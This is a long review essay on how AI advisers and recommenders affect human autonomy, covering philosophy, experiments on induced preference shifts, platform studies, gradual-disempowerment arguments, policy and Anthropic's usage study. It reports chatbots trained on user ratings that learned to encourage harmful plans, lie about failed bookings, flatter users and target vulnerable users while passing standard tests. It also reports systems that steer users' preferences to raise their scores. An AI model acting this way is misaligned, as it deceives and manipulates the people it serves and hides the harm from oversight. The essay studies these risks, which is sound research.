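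Such deference needs some grounds for trust. The people in Shaw and Nave's first experiment were poor at telling an assistant's right advice from its wrong advice. They could reasonably have expected the assistant to be good, so relying on it wasn't necessarily irrational, but the quality of their answers depended almost entirely on it. Anna can reduce this problem with her taxes by checking a few sums or by relying on the software's record with other people's returns.

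She can't check its record on quarrels in the same way. Raz also accepted that on some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. Choosing a friend or a career is a plausible example. Even if a program picked better husbands than most people do, many would still want to choose for themselves.

On moral questions, a person may also know the right answer without understanding it, as the philosopher Alison Hills described in 2009. In her example, Eleanor wonders whether it is wrong to eat meat and simply accepts a friend's word that it is. If the friend is reliable, Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she can't explain why or work out what follows for leather shoes. Similarly, a chatbot might correctly tell Anna to apologise. If her sister then asks what she is sorry for, Anna may have no answer, and the apology will be worth little.

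Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor" that bases its advice on values the user chooses. This deals with the objection that a company's values would replace the user's, but a user could still follow the advice without understanding it. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers prefer an assistant that asks questions, points out contradictions and leaves the conclusion to the user. Their model is better for Anna, though it takes more effort and she may not want it. Someone with ten minutes to decide whether to report a colleague may reasonably prefer an answer.

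### A tool as part of the mind

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a mind can extend beyond the head. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as another person would recall it. Because he always has the notebook with him and trusts it automatically, Clark and Chalmers count its contents among his beliefs. Daniel could say the same of his chatbot. If it is part of how he thinks, he gives up no more control by using it than by using his memory.

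Osler, drawing on the philosopher Richard Heersmink, treats this kind of integration as a matter of degree. It depends, among other things, on how easily people can reach the tool, how well it fits them and how little attention it takes to use. A chatbot that remembers Daniel's friends and imitates his style would score fairly highly. But unlike Otto's notebook, which contains what Otto has put there, the chatbot produces sentences that Daniel has never considered.

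Even if Daniel's chatbot is part of his mind, he may not control it. The unwilling addict's craving is part of his mind too, yet he isn't governing himself when he gives in to it. Osler describes Robert Clowes's updated case of "Cloud-Otto", who keeps his favourite places in New York in an app. When the company changes its subscription model, the free version replaces his list with popular tourist sights, but he still trusts the app as he would trust his memory.

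The GPT-4o update, for example, changed a familiar adviser without its users asking for it. If such tools are parts of people's minds, changing them without notice is more serious than changing an ordinary product. On the extended-mind view, Daniel therefore has a good answer to anyone who calls his chatbot a crutch, but also a stronger complaint against a company that alters it or takes it away.

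### Advice that increases autonomy

A chatbot can also make people more autonomous, on any of these accounts. It could tell Mira about musicians she has never heard of, which would widen her options in Raz's sense. It could help someone like Frankfurt's unwilling addict plan an evening away from the places where he buys drugs, so that he acts on the desire he endorses. A private conversation about what other wives do might give a woman like the one in Christman's example her first real chance to reflect on her upbringing. A person who has been taught to distrust her own judgement might recover some confidence by explaining her reasons and finding that they hold up.

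Better answers increase a person's autonomy if the person can use what they learned to pursue their own aims, but people can also get better answers by copying. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the participant who had leaned towards savings but put some money in a stock fund may have discovered a more suitable option, or may have followed the chatbot's suggestion simply because the chatbot made it. The final allocation is the same in both cases, so researchers would have to ask why the participant chose it, and whether they would still choose it after hearing the case for leaving all the money in savings.

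## Who is in control when a system shapes the preferences it serves?

Mira's streaming service can please her by finding music that suits her taste, or by changing her taste until it suits the music on offer. If the service measures only how much she enjoys what she hears, both methods raise its score. The second method causes an induced preference shift, which is a change in what a person wants caused by the system serving those wants. This doesn't require a plan to manipulate anyone, because a program that learns by trial and error keeps doing whatever raises its score.

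### Two months of music

Suppose Mira still loves jazz, and the service is choosing her music for the next two months. It measures success by how much she enjoys each month, rated from 0 to 10. She would give 6 to a month of varied music with plenty of jazz, because the service often misjudges which recordings she will like. She would give 4 to a month of quiet piano, but by the end of it she would prefer piano. She would then give 9 to a second month of piano, because the service can easily choose piano music she likes, and 3 to a month of the varied selection.

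| Who judges both months | Varied selection | Quiet piano | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira as she is in each month | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 9 = 13 | Piano |
| Mira as she was at the start | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 4 = 8 | Varied |
| Mira as she is at the end | 6 + 6 = 12 | 9 + 9 = 18 | Piano |
| An idealised Mira | 7 + 7 = 14 | 5 + 5 = 10 | Varied |

The service adds up her enjoyment as she reports it each month, so it plays piano. Steering her toward piano lowers the total by 2 points in the first month and raises it by 3 in every later month, so the advantage of steering grows the further ahead the service plans. A service that planned for only one month would play the varied selection.

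By the end, Mira approves of the piano and thinks well of the month she disliked, so the service would look successful in a customer survey. The idealised Mira knows both kinds of music well and no service has steered her, but she doesn't exist, so somebody has to decide what she would say. If she gave piano 8 points a month instead of 5, steering would score higher, by 16 to 14.

### Which self should judge?

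Developers usually train AI systems as if people's preferences never changed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out what happens when they do. A system's total score is

R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + …,

where a₁ and a₂ are its actions and R is the value of an action to the person. θ stands for everything about the person that affects her judgement, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. If θ can change, someone has to choose which version of the person goes into each term, and the mathematics doesn't make that choice.

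Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one, which lowers the system's score by 100 points, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one adds 100 points. If the system scores each step by Bob's state of mind at the time, it gets a higher total by converting him once it plans at least three steps ahead. They also prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the changed person yields a higher average score in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

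Making a system plan less far ahead is only a partial remedy. A system that looks one step ahead can't plan to change Bob's preferences for later gain, but it may still show him clickbait because it doesn't account for the trust it will lose later.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing whose judgement counts, and found a serious flaw in each. Judging by the person's final state rewards any change that she ends up approving of. Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary training on human feedback to this rule, since raters judge a reply after it has affected them. Judging by the initial state can trap someone in views she would have outgrown, and it doesn't stop the system from changing her. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition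 would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

A more cautious rule allows only plans that every possible version of the person prefers to having no system. This would stop the service from steering Mira, but it would often forbid the service from doing anything. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

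### Sour grapes and new selves

Philosophers were discussing this difficulty before recommender systems existed. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster described adaptive preferences, which people form when they unknowingly adjust their wants to what they can get, like the fox who decides he doesn't want the grapes he can't reach. Such people's satisfaction is poor evidence that others have treated them well, so a theory that counts only satisfied preferences would justify taking options away from people who then stop wanting them.

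Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning, since people who try something new may discover that they like it. He suggested that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the options change, while preferences based on experience of both alternatives tend to last. The service could test this by filling Mira's home page with jazz for a few months. If she went back to jazz, her love of piano was probably an adaptation to what she had been shown. If she didn't, the test couldn't show whether she had learned something about herself or the steering had changed her for good.

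L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices that change the person who makes them. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. You can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one, and by then you will value different things. Asking vampires won't tell you whether to accept, because their enthusiasm may be a result of the change. Paul thinks having a child can be similar. She suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

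Mira could answer that question about piano, but the service never prompted her to. Her case is less extreme than Paul's, since she can listen to piano for an evening and go back to jazz. But no single evening changes her much, so there is no particular moment when someone should have asked her.

None of Mira's possible selves is a neutral judge. Her earlier self has a stake in jazz and her later self has a stake in piano, and anyone constructing an idealised self must first decide which influences count as distortions. Leaving her alone isn't neutral either, because the radio and her friends would shape her taste instead. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same influence can look desirable if only the story around Bob's numbers changes. With different labels, the numbers could fit a tutor who gets a reluctant pupil to love reading.

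Some changes can still be worse than others. Bob's new beliefs are false, which is a reason not to convert him, whatever he thinks before or after the change. But that reason depends on a standard of truth, which a system that measures only satisfaction lacks. There may be no comparable standard for Mira's taste in music.

### Programs that change their users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that a program's tendency to change its users can depend on a detail of its training. A program that predicts clicks on news articles can become more accurate by learning what readers like or by making readers more predictable.

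The researchers first used a simple game that a program plays in rounds. One move, "defect", earns half a point more than the alternative in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. The researchers wanted the program to maximize only its score in the current round, and ordinary training usually taught it to defect, as intended. Then they trained many copies at once, repeatedly replacing the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Programs now often learned to give up points in the current round to score higher in the next, although the researchers had not changed the scoring rules.

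The same selection in a simulated news site made readers' interests change faster and further. The researchers designed the simulation so that seeing a topic increases interest in it, so the result shows only that selection can strengthen such an effect. The extra change appeared only in programs that predicted more than 60 per cent of clicks correctly, which suggests that more accurate programs are more likely to learn to influence readers in this way. Moving programs between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own influence, largely solved the problem in the game but not in the news simulation.

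A company runs a similar selection when it tries several versions of a feed and keeps the ones with the highest engagement after a month. It could end up with a feed that changes people's interests without anyone at the company having considered doing so.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured how much a recommender might change people's tastes. They simulated users who tend to adopt tastes that the available content easily satisfies, and made some tastes more predictable than others. One recommender maximised engagement at the next step, and another over the long term. A third also aimed for the long term, but its training rewarded choices that would suit users' initial tastes and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The table shows how users' choices scored by three standards.

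| Recommender | By users' tastes at the time | By their initial tastes | By their tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long term, with safeguards | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender had the most satisfied users by its own measure, but its selections had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original tastes. The safeguards prevented this. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but few companies would agree, since engagement was about 30 per cent lower with the safeguards (5.28, compared with 7.49).

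To use such safeguards, a company would have to predict how its recommender will change people. The researchers trained a model to make this prediction from records of what simulated users had seen and chosen. It ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated how well the one without safeguards would do. The researchers had also designed the simulation so that the recommender would benefit from steering users, which they say is not true of every real setting.

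### Chatbots that learn whom to manipulate

Unlike a recommender, which can choose only from existing items, a chatbot can write something for one particular person. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training and behaved well almost everywhere at the start.

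Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to do harm. In conversations that resembled therapy, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a booking failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded. When users were undecided about something harmful, such as trying cigarettes, it left out the risks, because simulated users who went ahead had a good time and gave better ratings afterwards.

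At first, all the simulated users rewarded such behaviour. Williams and colleagues then reduced the share to 2 per cent in the therapy conversations. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This makes the harm hard to discover. If Anna's friend tries the chatbot and gets sensible answers, Anna learns little about how it treats her. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

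The remedies worked only partly. The chatbot still learned the harmful behaviour even when up to three quarters of its training data came from safety datasets. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better and stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings. But the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

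The descriptions of the vulnerable users in the main experiment implied that they were gullible or overdependent, which real users rarely say about themselves. Williams and colleagues report that the result also held without such obvious clues. They tested no real people, and their simulated ratings are only a guess at how vulnerable people behave. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to identify and exploit such users if they exist and their conversations reveal that they are vulnerable.

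OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 also used user ratings, but there is no public evidence that the model singled out vulnerable people. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives better evidence that a chatbot can change what real people want, since the relationship-seeking versions left people more inclined to seek AI companionship. But the researchers set the chatbot's friendliness themselves, so the trial doesn't show that training for engagement would produce the same behavior.

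### Do real recommenders change tastes and views?

In 2020, Holtz and colleagues reported a large randomised experiment at Spotify. Some users received podcast recommendations based on their own listening, and others saw podcasts popular with people like them. The personalised group streamed about 29 per cent more podcasts, but each person's selection was about 12 per cent less varied. Their listening also changed in parts of the app that the experiment hadn't touched. This could mean that their tastes or habits had shifted, or only that they were following up shows they had just discovered.

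Several large experiments found that changing people's feeds or recommendations had little or no measurable effect on their political views. Around the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave more than 20,000 Facebook users and more than 20,000 Instagram users either the usual algorithmic feed or a chronological one. After three months, people with the chronological feed had spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes had not measurably changed. In a companion experiment, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut the content Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, also without a measurable effect on attitudes. Liu and colleagues (2025) built a video site resembling YouTube and gave people slanted recommendations. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, this had little effect on their opinions.

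These results count against the idea that feeds quickly change people's politics. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of use, because the Facebook and Instagram users had already used an algorithmic feed before the experiment removed it. Meta, which owns both platforms, had also temporarily changed its ordinary feed around the election to reduce misinformation, so the comparison may not apply at other times.

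*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) shows why removing an algorithm may reveal so little about its influence. In 2023 the researchers randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a time-ordered feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several current issues, such as the war in Ukraine, but their party loyalty didn't change. People who switched it off didn't shift the other way. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept seeing those activists' posts after it was switched off because they still followed them.

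The content of a feed can also change how its users feel. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed how often X users saw posts expressing hostility to the other party. Seeing fewer made people feel warmer towards that party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more had the opposite effect.

Recommenders can therefore change some views, at least on some platforms. None of these experiments tested whether a recommender steers people towards views because people who hold them are easier to satisfy. X's algorithm could have promoted conservative activists simply because their posts attracted replies. To detect the strategy seen in the simulations, researchers would need to compare how real users' tastes change over months under recommenders that plan over different periods, which only the platforms can easily do.

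### Who could change the outcome?

Mira presses play and can cancel her subscription, but she may not be fully in control, because the service can change whether she wants to leave. She has more control if she can see how her listening has shifted, tell the service to stop using her recent history, and find music in other ways, though these options help only if she already wants something different.

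The developer has more power over the result. It chooses what to measure, how far ahead the system plans and whether to include safeguards. It can also withdraw a bad version for everyone at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But it may not discover that a version is bad until people are using it.

Competition limits what developers will do with this power. If safeguards reduce engagement by 30 per cent, as in the simulation, a company that adopts them alone may lose revenue to one that doesn't. High engagement doesn't prove that users are getting what they want. In an audit of Twitter, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that the engagement-based feed favoured angry posts about political opponents, and that users didn't prefer the political posts it selected for them. Ranking posts by what users say they want wouldn't solve the whole problem, because a system can also change what users say,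 as the table for Mira shows.

Nobody chose the direction in which people's tastes moved, so in one sense nobody is in control. But the developer could measure the movement and stop it, and that kind of control matters more for responsibility. A company that doesn't know what its system is doing to people's preferences may still be able to find out, while users usually can't.

### Gradual disempowerment

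*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the worry from one person's tastes to whole societies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI takes over these roles, companies and states will have less reason to respond to what people want. These losses of influence can reinforce one another. Companies that no longer depend on workers may lobby for laws that suit them, and a culture made largely by machines may persuade people to accept the result.

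This could happen without a sudden breakthrough or any hostile AI. Each step might look reasonable. For example, a firm that replaces a slow human department with a better automated one is doing what its customers want. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They think preventing it would take international coordination and regulation as well as research.

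Their argument has some support from history. Governments that rely on oil revenue instead of taxes are often less accountable to their citizens, though political scientists dispute how strong the link is. The argument is still a chain of plausible steps, and nobody has measured whether human influence is declining, or how quickly.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios, which it says all assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is open to doubt, because people who are losing their jobs and influence can strike, vote or pass laws, and any of these might slow the technology. Another objection is that people with capable and loyal AI advisers would see the danger coming and use those advisers to prevent it.

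People will resist losing influence over their society only if they still want it. If the systems they rely on make them content without it, they may not object, much as the fox in Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* stops wanting the grapes he cannot reach. But the experiments on political feeds give little reason to think that present systems can make people content in this way, and people can also become angrier as they lose power.

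### What OpenAI asks of its models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The company released a new version on 29 October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version is organised around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves".

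The new version also addresses the choice between a person's present wishes and her idealised ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against both optimising for immediate approval and privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model, called GPT in the document, should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. It may raise these points, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. If Anna asks for help with an angry email to her sister, GPT can mention that she might regret it, and then leave the choice to her.

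This is a sensible use of an idealised self because it leads the model to ask Anna a question instead of judging her. It works less well for Mira, because her taste changes gradually and she never makes a request that would give a model a chance to raise the matter. Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model what to do in difficult cases.

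The Spec also tells GPT to approach questions objectively unless someone asks for a particular perspective, and not to infer such a wish from what it thinks the user would like to hear. Following this rule would remove much of the flattery that training on approval encourages. But OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

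OpenAI keeps the power to write the rules and train the models, while developers and users give instructions within those rules. OpenAI's earlier *our approach to the model spec* says the company doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But OpenAI can't avoid every such judgement, because deciding that a model should ask Anna to reflect before she sends the email, and how often, already favours one version of her over another.

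### What European law prohibits

The Model Spec is a company's statement about its own products, whereas Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act is binding law. Its first bans have applied since February 2025. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

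A separate ban covers systems that distort people's behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also applies only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Companies that break either rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Both bans apply whether distortion is a system's objective or only its effect, and the law's preamble adds that the company need not have intended the harm. A chatbot that learned manipulation from ratings without anyone planning it, like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which encouraged susceptible users to take drugs, might break the law. But gullibility alone isn't on the list of vulnerabilities, so a regulator might have to rely on the ban on manipulative techniques and argue about whether a technique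 nobody designed can be "purposefully" manipulative.

The service that steered Mira towards piano would almost certainly be legal, because she has suffered no significant harm. A regulator would also have to show that she made decisions she would not otherwise have made, which would require knowing what she would have come to like without the service.

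## How often do chatbots put users' own judgement at risk in ordinary use?

Experiments can show that a chatbot can change what people believe or do, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied this question in about 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer website for Anthropic's chatbot Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, nobody read the conversations; language models sorted them and summarised what they had in common.

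### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that she holds inaccurate beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't authentically hers, or acts against her own values. Anna could be disempowered in all three ways. The chatbot might confirm her mistaken belief that her sister never cared. It might tell Anna that self-respect matters more than loyalty to family, and she might adopt that view although she has always believed the opposite. Or it might write the message that ends contact, and Anna might send it without noticing that it is crueller than she wanted to be.

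Losing a skill counts as a risk to a person's judgement only if she needs that skill to see the world accurately or to act on her values. Deferring to advice doesn't count by itself.

A conversation rarely shows what a person's values are. For example, a chat log may show that a user asked for a script and promised to send it, but not whether the script expressed what they felt. The researchers therefore mostly measured the potential for harm. They compare this to the risk created by a doctor's power over a patient's treatment and understanding of it, which exists even if the doctor uses that power exactly as the patient would wish. The researchers counted harm as actual only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user who regretted sending a message or had acted on a false belief.

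They also looked for four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: treating the chatbot as an authority, being attached to it, depending on it to get through the day, and being vulnerable, for example because of a bereavement or an abusive partner.

### How common it was

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as most requests for help with code, which left about 7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on every measure. The table gives the approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the research, as shares of all 1.5 million conversations.

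| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements handed over | The user trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value-laden actions handed over | The user leaves decisions in many parts of life to the chatbot | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

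Only about 2 per cent of conversations had even mild potential for distorted beliefs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports markers of sycophancy in more than 80 per cent of chatbots' messages. The two figures measure different things, but the gap between them suggests that conversations in such logs are highly unusual.

Rare events can still affect many people. Sharma and colleagues convert their rates into daily counts for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. The last two rows use the same assumption to convert their figures for actual harm.

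| | Share of conversations | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Severe user vulnerability | about 0.3% | 300,000 |
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs of actually distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs of actions against the user's values | 0.018% | 18,000 |

These totals are based on the assumption that other chatbots behave like Claude and attract similar users. They also count conversations rather than people, so someone who comes back every evening can be counted many times.

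About 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs showed signs of actually having done so. For actions, the share was about 2%. There were no signs of actual distortion of value judgements, but people seldom say they have adopted someone else's values, and may not know it.

The overall rates are a poor guide to a conversation like Anna's. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm (the chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5 per cent). The figure was about 5 per cent for health and for society and culture. It was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use and so pulled the average down.

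### What happened in the riskier conversations

Most of the potential for distorted beliefs came from chatbots agreeing sycophantically with users; they rarely made things up. The most common subject was what other people think or feel, which is what Anna wants to know about her sister. These conversations tended to escalate as users built on each confirmation and asked for another.

People who let Claude make value judgements for them typically asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude judged the other person without having heard from them. Requests for Claude to act on a user's behalf were most often for complete messages. One summary describes users who had Claude write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges and tell them how many hours to wait before sending each one.

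Another summary covers about 50 cases in which people sent such messages to partners or relatives and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A model wrote these summaries, and the quoted phrases are illustrative, not exact. People who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them.

The summaries also describe reassurance-seeking, which trials of chatbots and loneliness did not measure. Some users kept asking the same anxious question despite consistent answers. Claude often pointed out the pattern, and users often admitted it but continued to ask. This shows that the habit exists, but not that the relief from each answer caused the next question.

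Potential harm was generally more common when the amplifying factors were more severe. But the same model rated the factors and the harm from the same text, so a dramatic conversation could have pushed both ratings up.

### Do users object?

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up than average on all three measures. The pattern held across subjects, so it arises not only because people rate help with a break-up more highly than help with code. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

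Conversations with signs of actually distorted beliefs also received above-average approval, as we would expect if people can't tell that their new belief is false. Approval was below average where people seemed to have acted against their values, but this is almost true by definition because regret is one of the signs of such cases. The paper reports a similar drop for value judgements, but the team had found no clear example of that harm when it built the test, so this result deserves little weight.

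Training on such ratings could teach a chatbot to take over more of its users' judgement, much as it can teach flattery. To see whether Anthropic's own methods would have this effect, the team tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used 360 invented conversations designed to prompt a chatbot to overstep, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. Letting the preference model pick from more replies barely changed how often the chosen reply was disempowering. Unlike users, who seemed to prefer disempowering replies, the preference model didn't favour them, but it didn't reliably penalise them either.

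This test was strict. When a user asked for a moral verdict, simply giving one counted as disempowering, so a friend who told Anna to apologise would have failed too. The model that graded the replies was inconsistent, and sometimes passed advice only because it came with a phrase like "but you know best".

### The rise during 2025

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm grew over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. That rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase took several months, and a change in the model alone should have caused a sudden jump. Users also brought up risky subjects more often, though this can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those subjects.

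The mix of people who rate their conversations may have changed. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are risky and 400 are complaints about wrong answers or broken code. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100, the share of risky conversations rises from 5 to 7 per cent, although nobody is worse off. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles with a chatbot. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, which counts somewhat against the explanation that newer models flattered people more. Sharma and colleagues suspect several causes but don't claim to know how much each contributed.

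### How far to trust the rates

A person labelled 50 conversations to check the ratings given by Opus 4.5. Opus chose the same level in 74 per cent of ratings and came within one level in 96 per cent. That is decent agreement, but it can't confirm that only 0.076 per cent of conversations deserve a "severe" rating for distorted beliefs. Of every 100,000 conversations, about 7,350 passed the first filter and 76 received that rating. If Opus wrongly gave it to just one in 200 of the 7,350, about half of the 76 would be mistakes, and a check on 50 conversations is far too small to rule that out.

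Other errors make the rates too low. In a separate check, the first filter removed about 12 per cent of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues also think they missed much of the actual harm, since someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. They call their figures for actual harm a likely lower bound, but false alarms could outnumber the missed cases. Some users may also have held their false beliefs before they started using Claude.

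The summaries need more caution than the rates. In its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Anthropic later warned outside researchers that this tool's descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". For example, they may describe ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". The company advises against using the descriptions to estimate how common a harm is. The warning applies mainly to the accounts of how conversations went wrong, because the rates in the tables come from a rating scale on which the judge could answer "none".

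The judge also assessed each conversation separately, so its assessments couldn't account for whether Anna made up with her sister the next day or had asked Claude about every decision for six months.

To interpret the 8 per cent for relationships, we also need to know what happens when people ask someone else. Anna's best friend might have called her sister toxic and dictated the same message, and an internet forum might have been even harsher. Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots affirm people's actions far more often than human advisers do, so a chatbot may well carry more risk, at least from flattery. Researchers could test this by applying the same scale to advice that people give one another, but nobody seems to have done so.

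Finally, Anthropic was studying its own product. It had an interest in low numbers, though it published several unwelcome findings, including the rise over 2025 and the higher approval for risky conversations. Outsiders can reuse its published rating instructions, but they can't check the ratings against the original conversations.

### What outside researchers can see

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes limited access to real conversations as a general problem for research on autonomy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who reviewed the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, define autonomy as having values of one's own and being able to act on them, and say that both depend on competence. Losing the ability to reason or plan therefore matters more on their account than on Sharma's.

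Bengio and colleagues find the strongest evidence for the risk of over-reliance on AI. In one experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took more effort. Bengio and colleagues also cite the Polish colonoscopy study as evidence that using AI can weaken skills. They call the evidence on emotional dependence and mental health early and mixed. They consider it "highly speculative" that individual losses of autonomy could add up to harm across society, partly because researchers have no agreed way to measure autonomy and few long-term studies.

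Anthropic has since given some outsiders limited access. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Each team wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations. The teams saw only grouped results. Anthropic could check their work for accuracy and for risks to privacy, security or its own confidential information, but it couldn't stop them from publishing unwelcome findings.

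In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), the Stanford team of Shao, Zhao and colleagues found that people led the work in 72 per cent of conversations, while Claude did most or all of it in 18 per cent. Users reworked Claude's answers far more often than they used them unchanged. Of the conversations that involved a task with clear stakes, 56 per cent concerned something that affected other people, was hard to undo or could otherwise do serious damage. About a third of all conversations involved no task with clear stakes, so the share of the total is closer to 37 per cent, although Anthropic reported it as over half.

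These results seem more reassuring than Sharma's, but the two teams measured different things. Anna would probably count as leading the work if she asked all the questions, rejected the first draft and told Claude to make the message firmer, but she could still end up with a false belief about her sister.

The Stanford results are also less clear for the most serious tasks. From the second-highest to the highest level of stakes, the share of conversations in which users mainly reworked the answer fell from 60 to 52 per cent, and the share in which they mainly asked for explanations rose from 11 to 21 per cent. Shao and colleagues read this in one place as closer scrutiny and in another as a possible weakening of human oversight. Either could be right, since people ask for explanations both when they doubt an answer and when they don't know enough to change it. The exact percentages are uncertain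 because the team checked each of its questions on only ten public conversations, rewording it until Claude's answers matched their own on all ten.

None of the three teams set out to repeat Sharma's measurements, but the AI Observatory might make that possible without a company's help. Guo describes this collection in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. It contains 24,521 conversations, which 5,000 users of 52 models agreed to share between 2023 and 2025. If Claude's rates held for these chatbots, only about 19 conversations would have severe potential for distorted beliefs, and people who agree to share their chats may leave out the most personal ones. But roughly 200 to 450 should have moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm. That would be enough for a first test of whether other chatbots carry a similar risk, using Sharma's published instructions and human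 readers to check the ratings.
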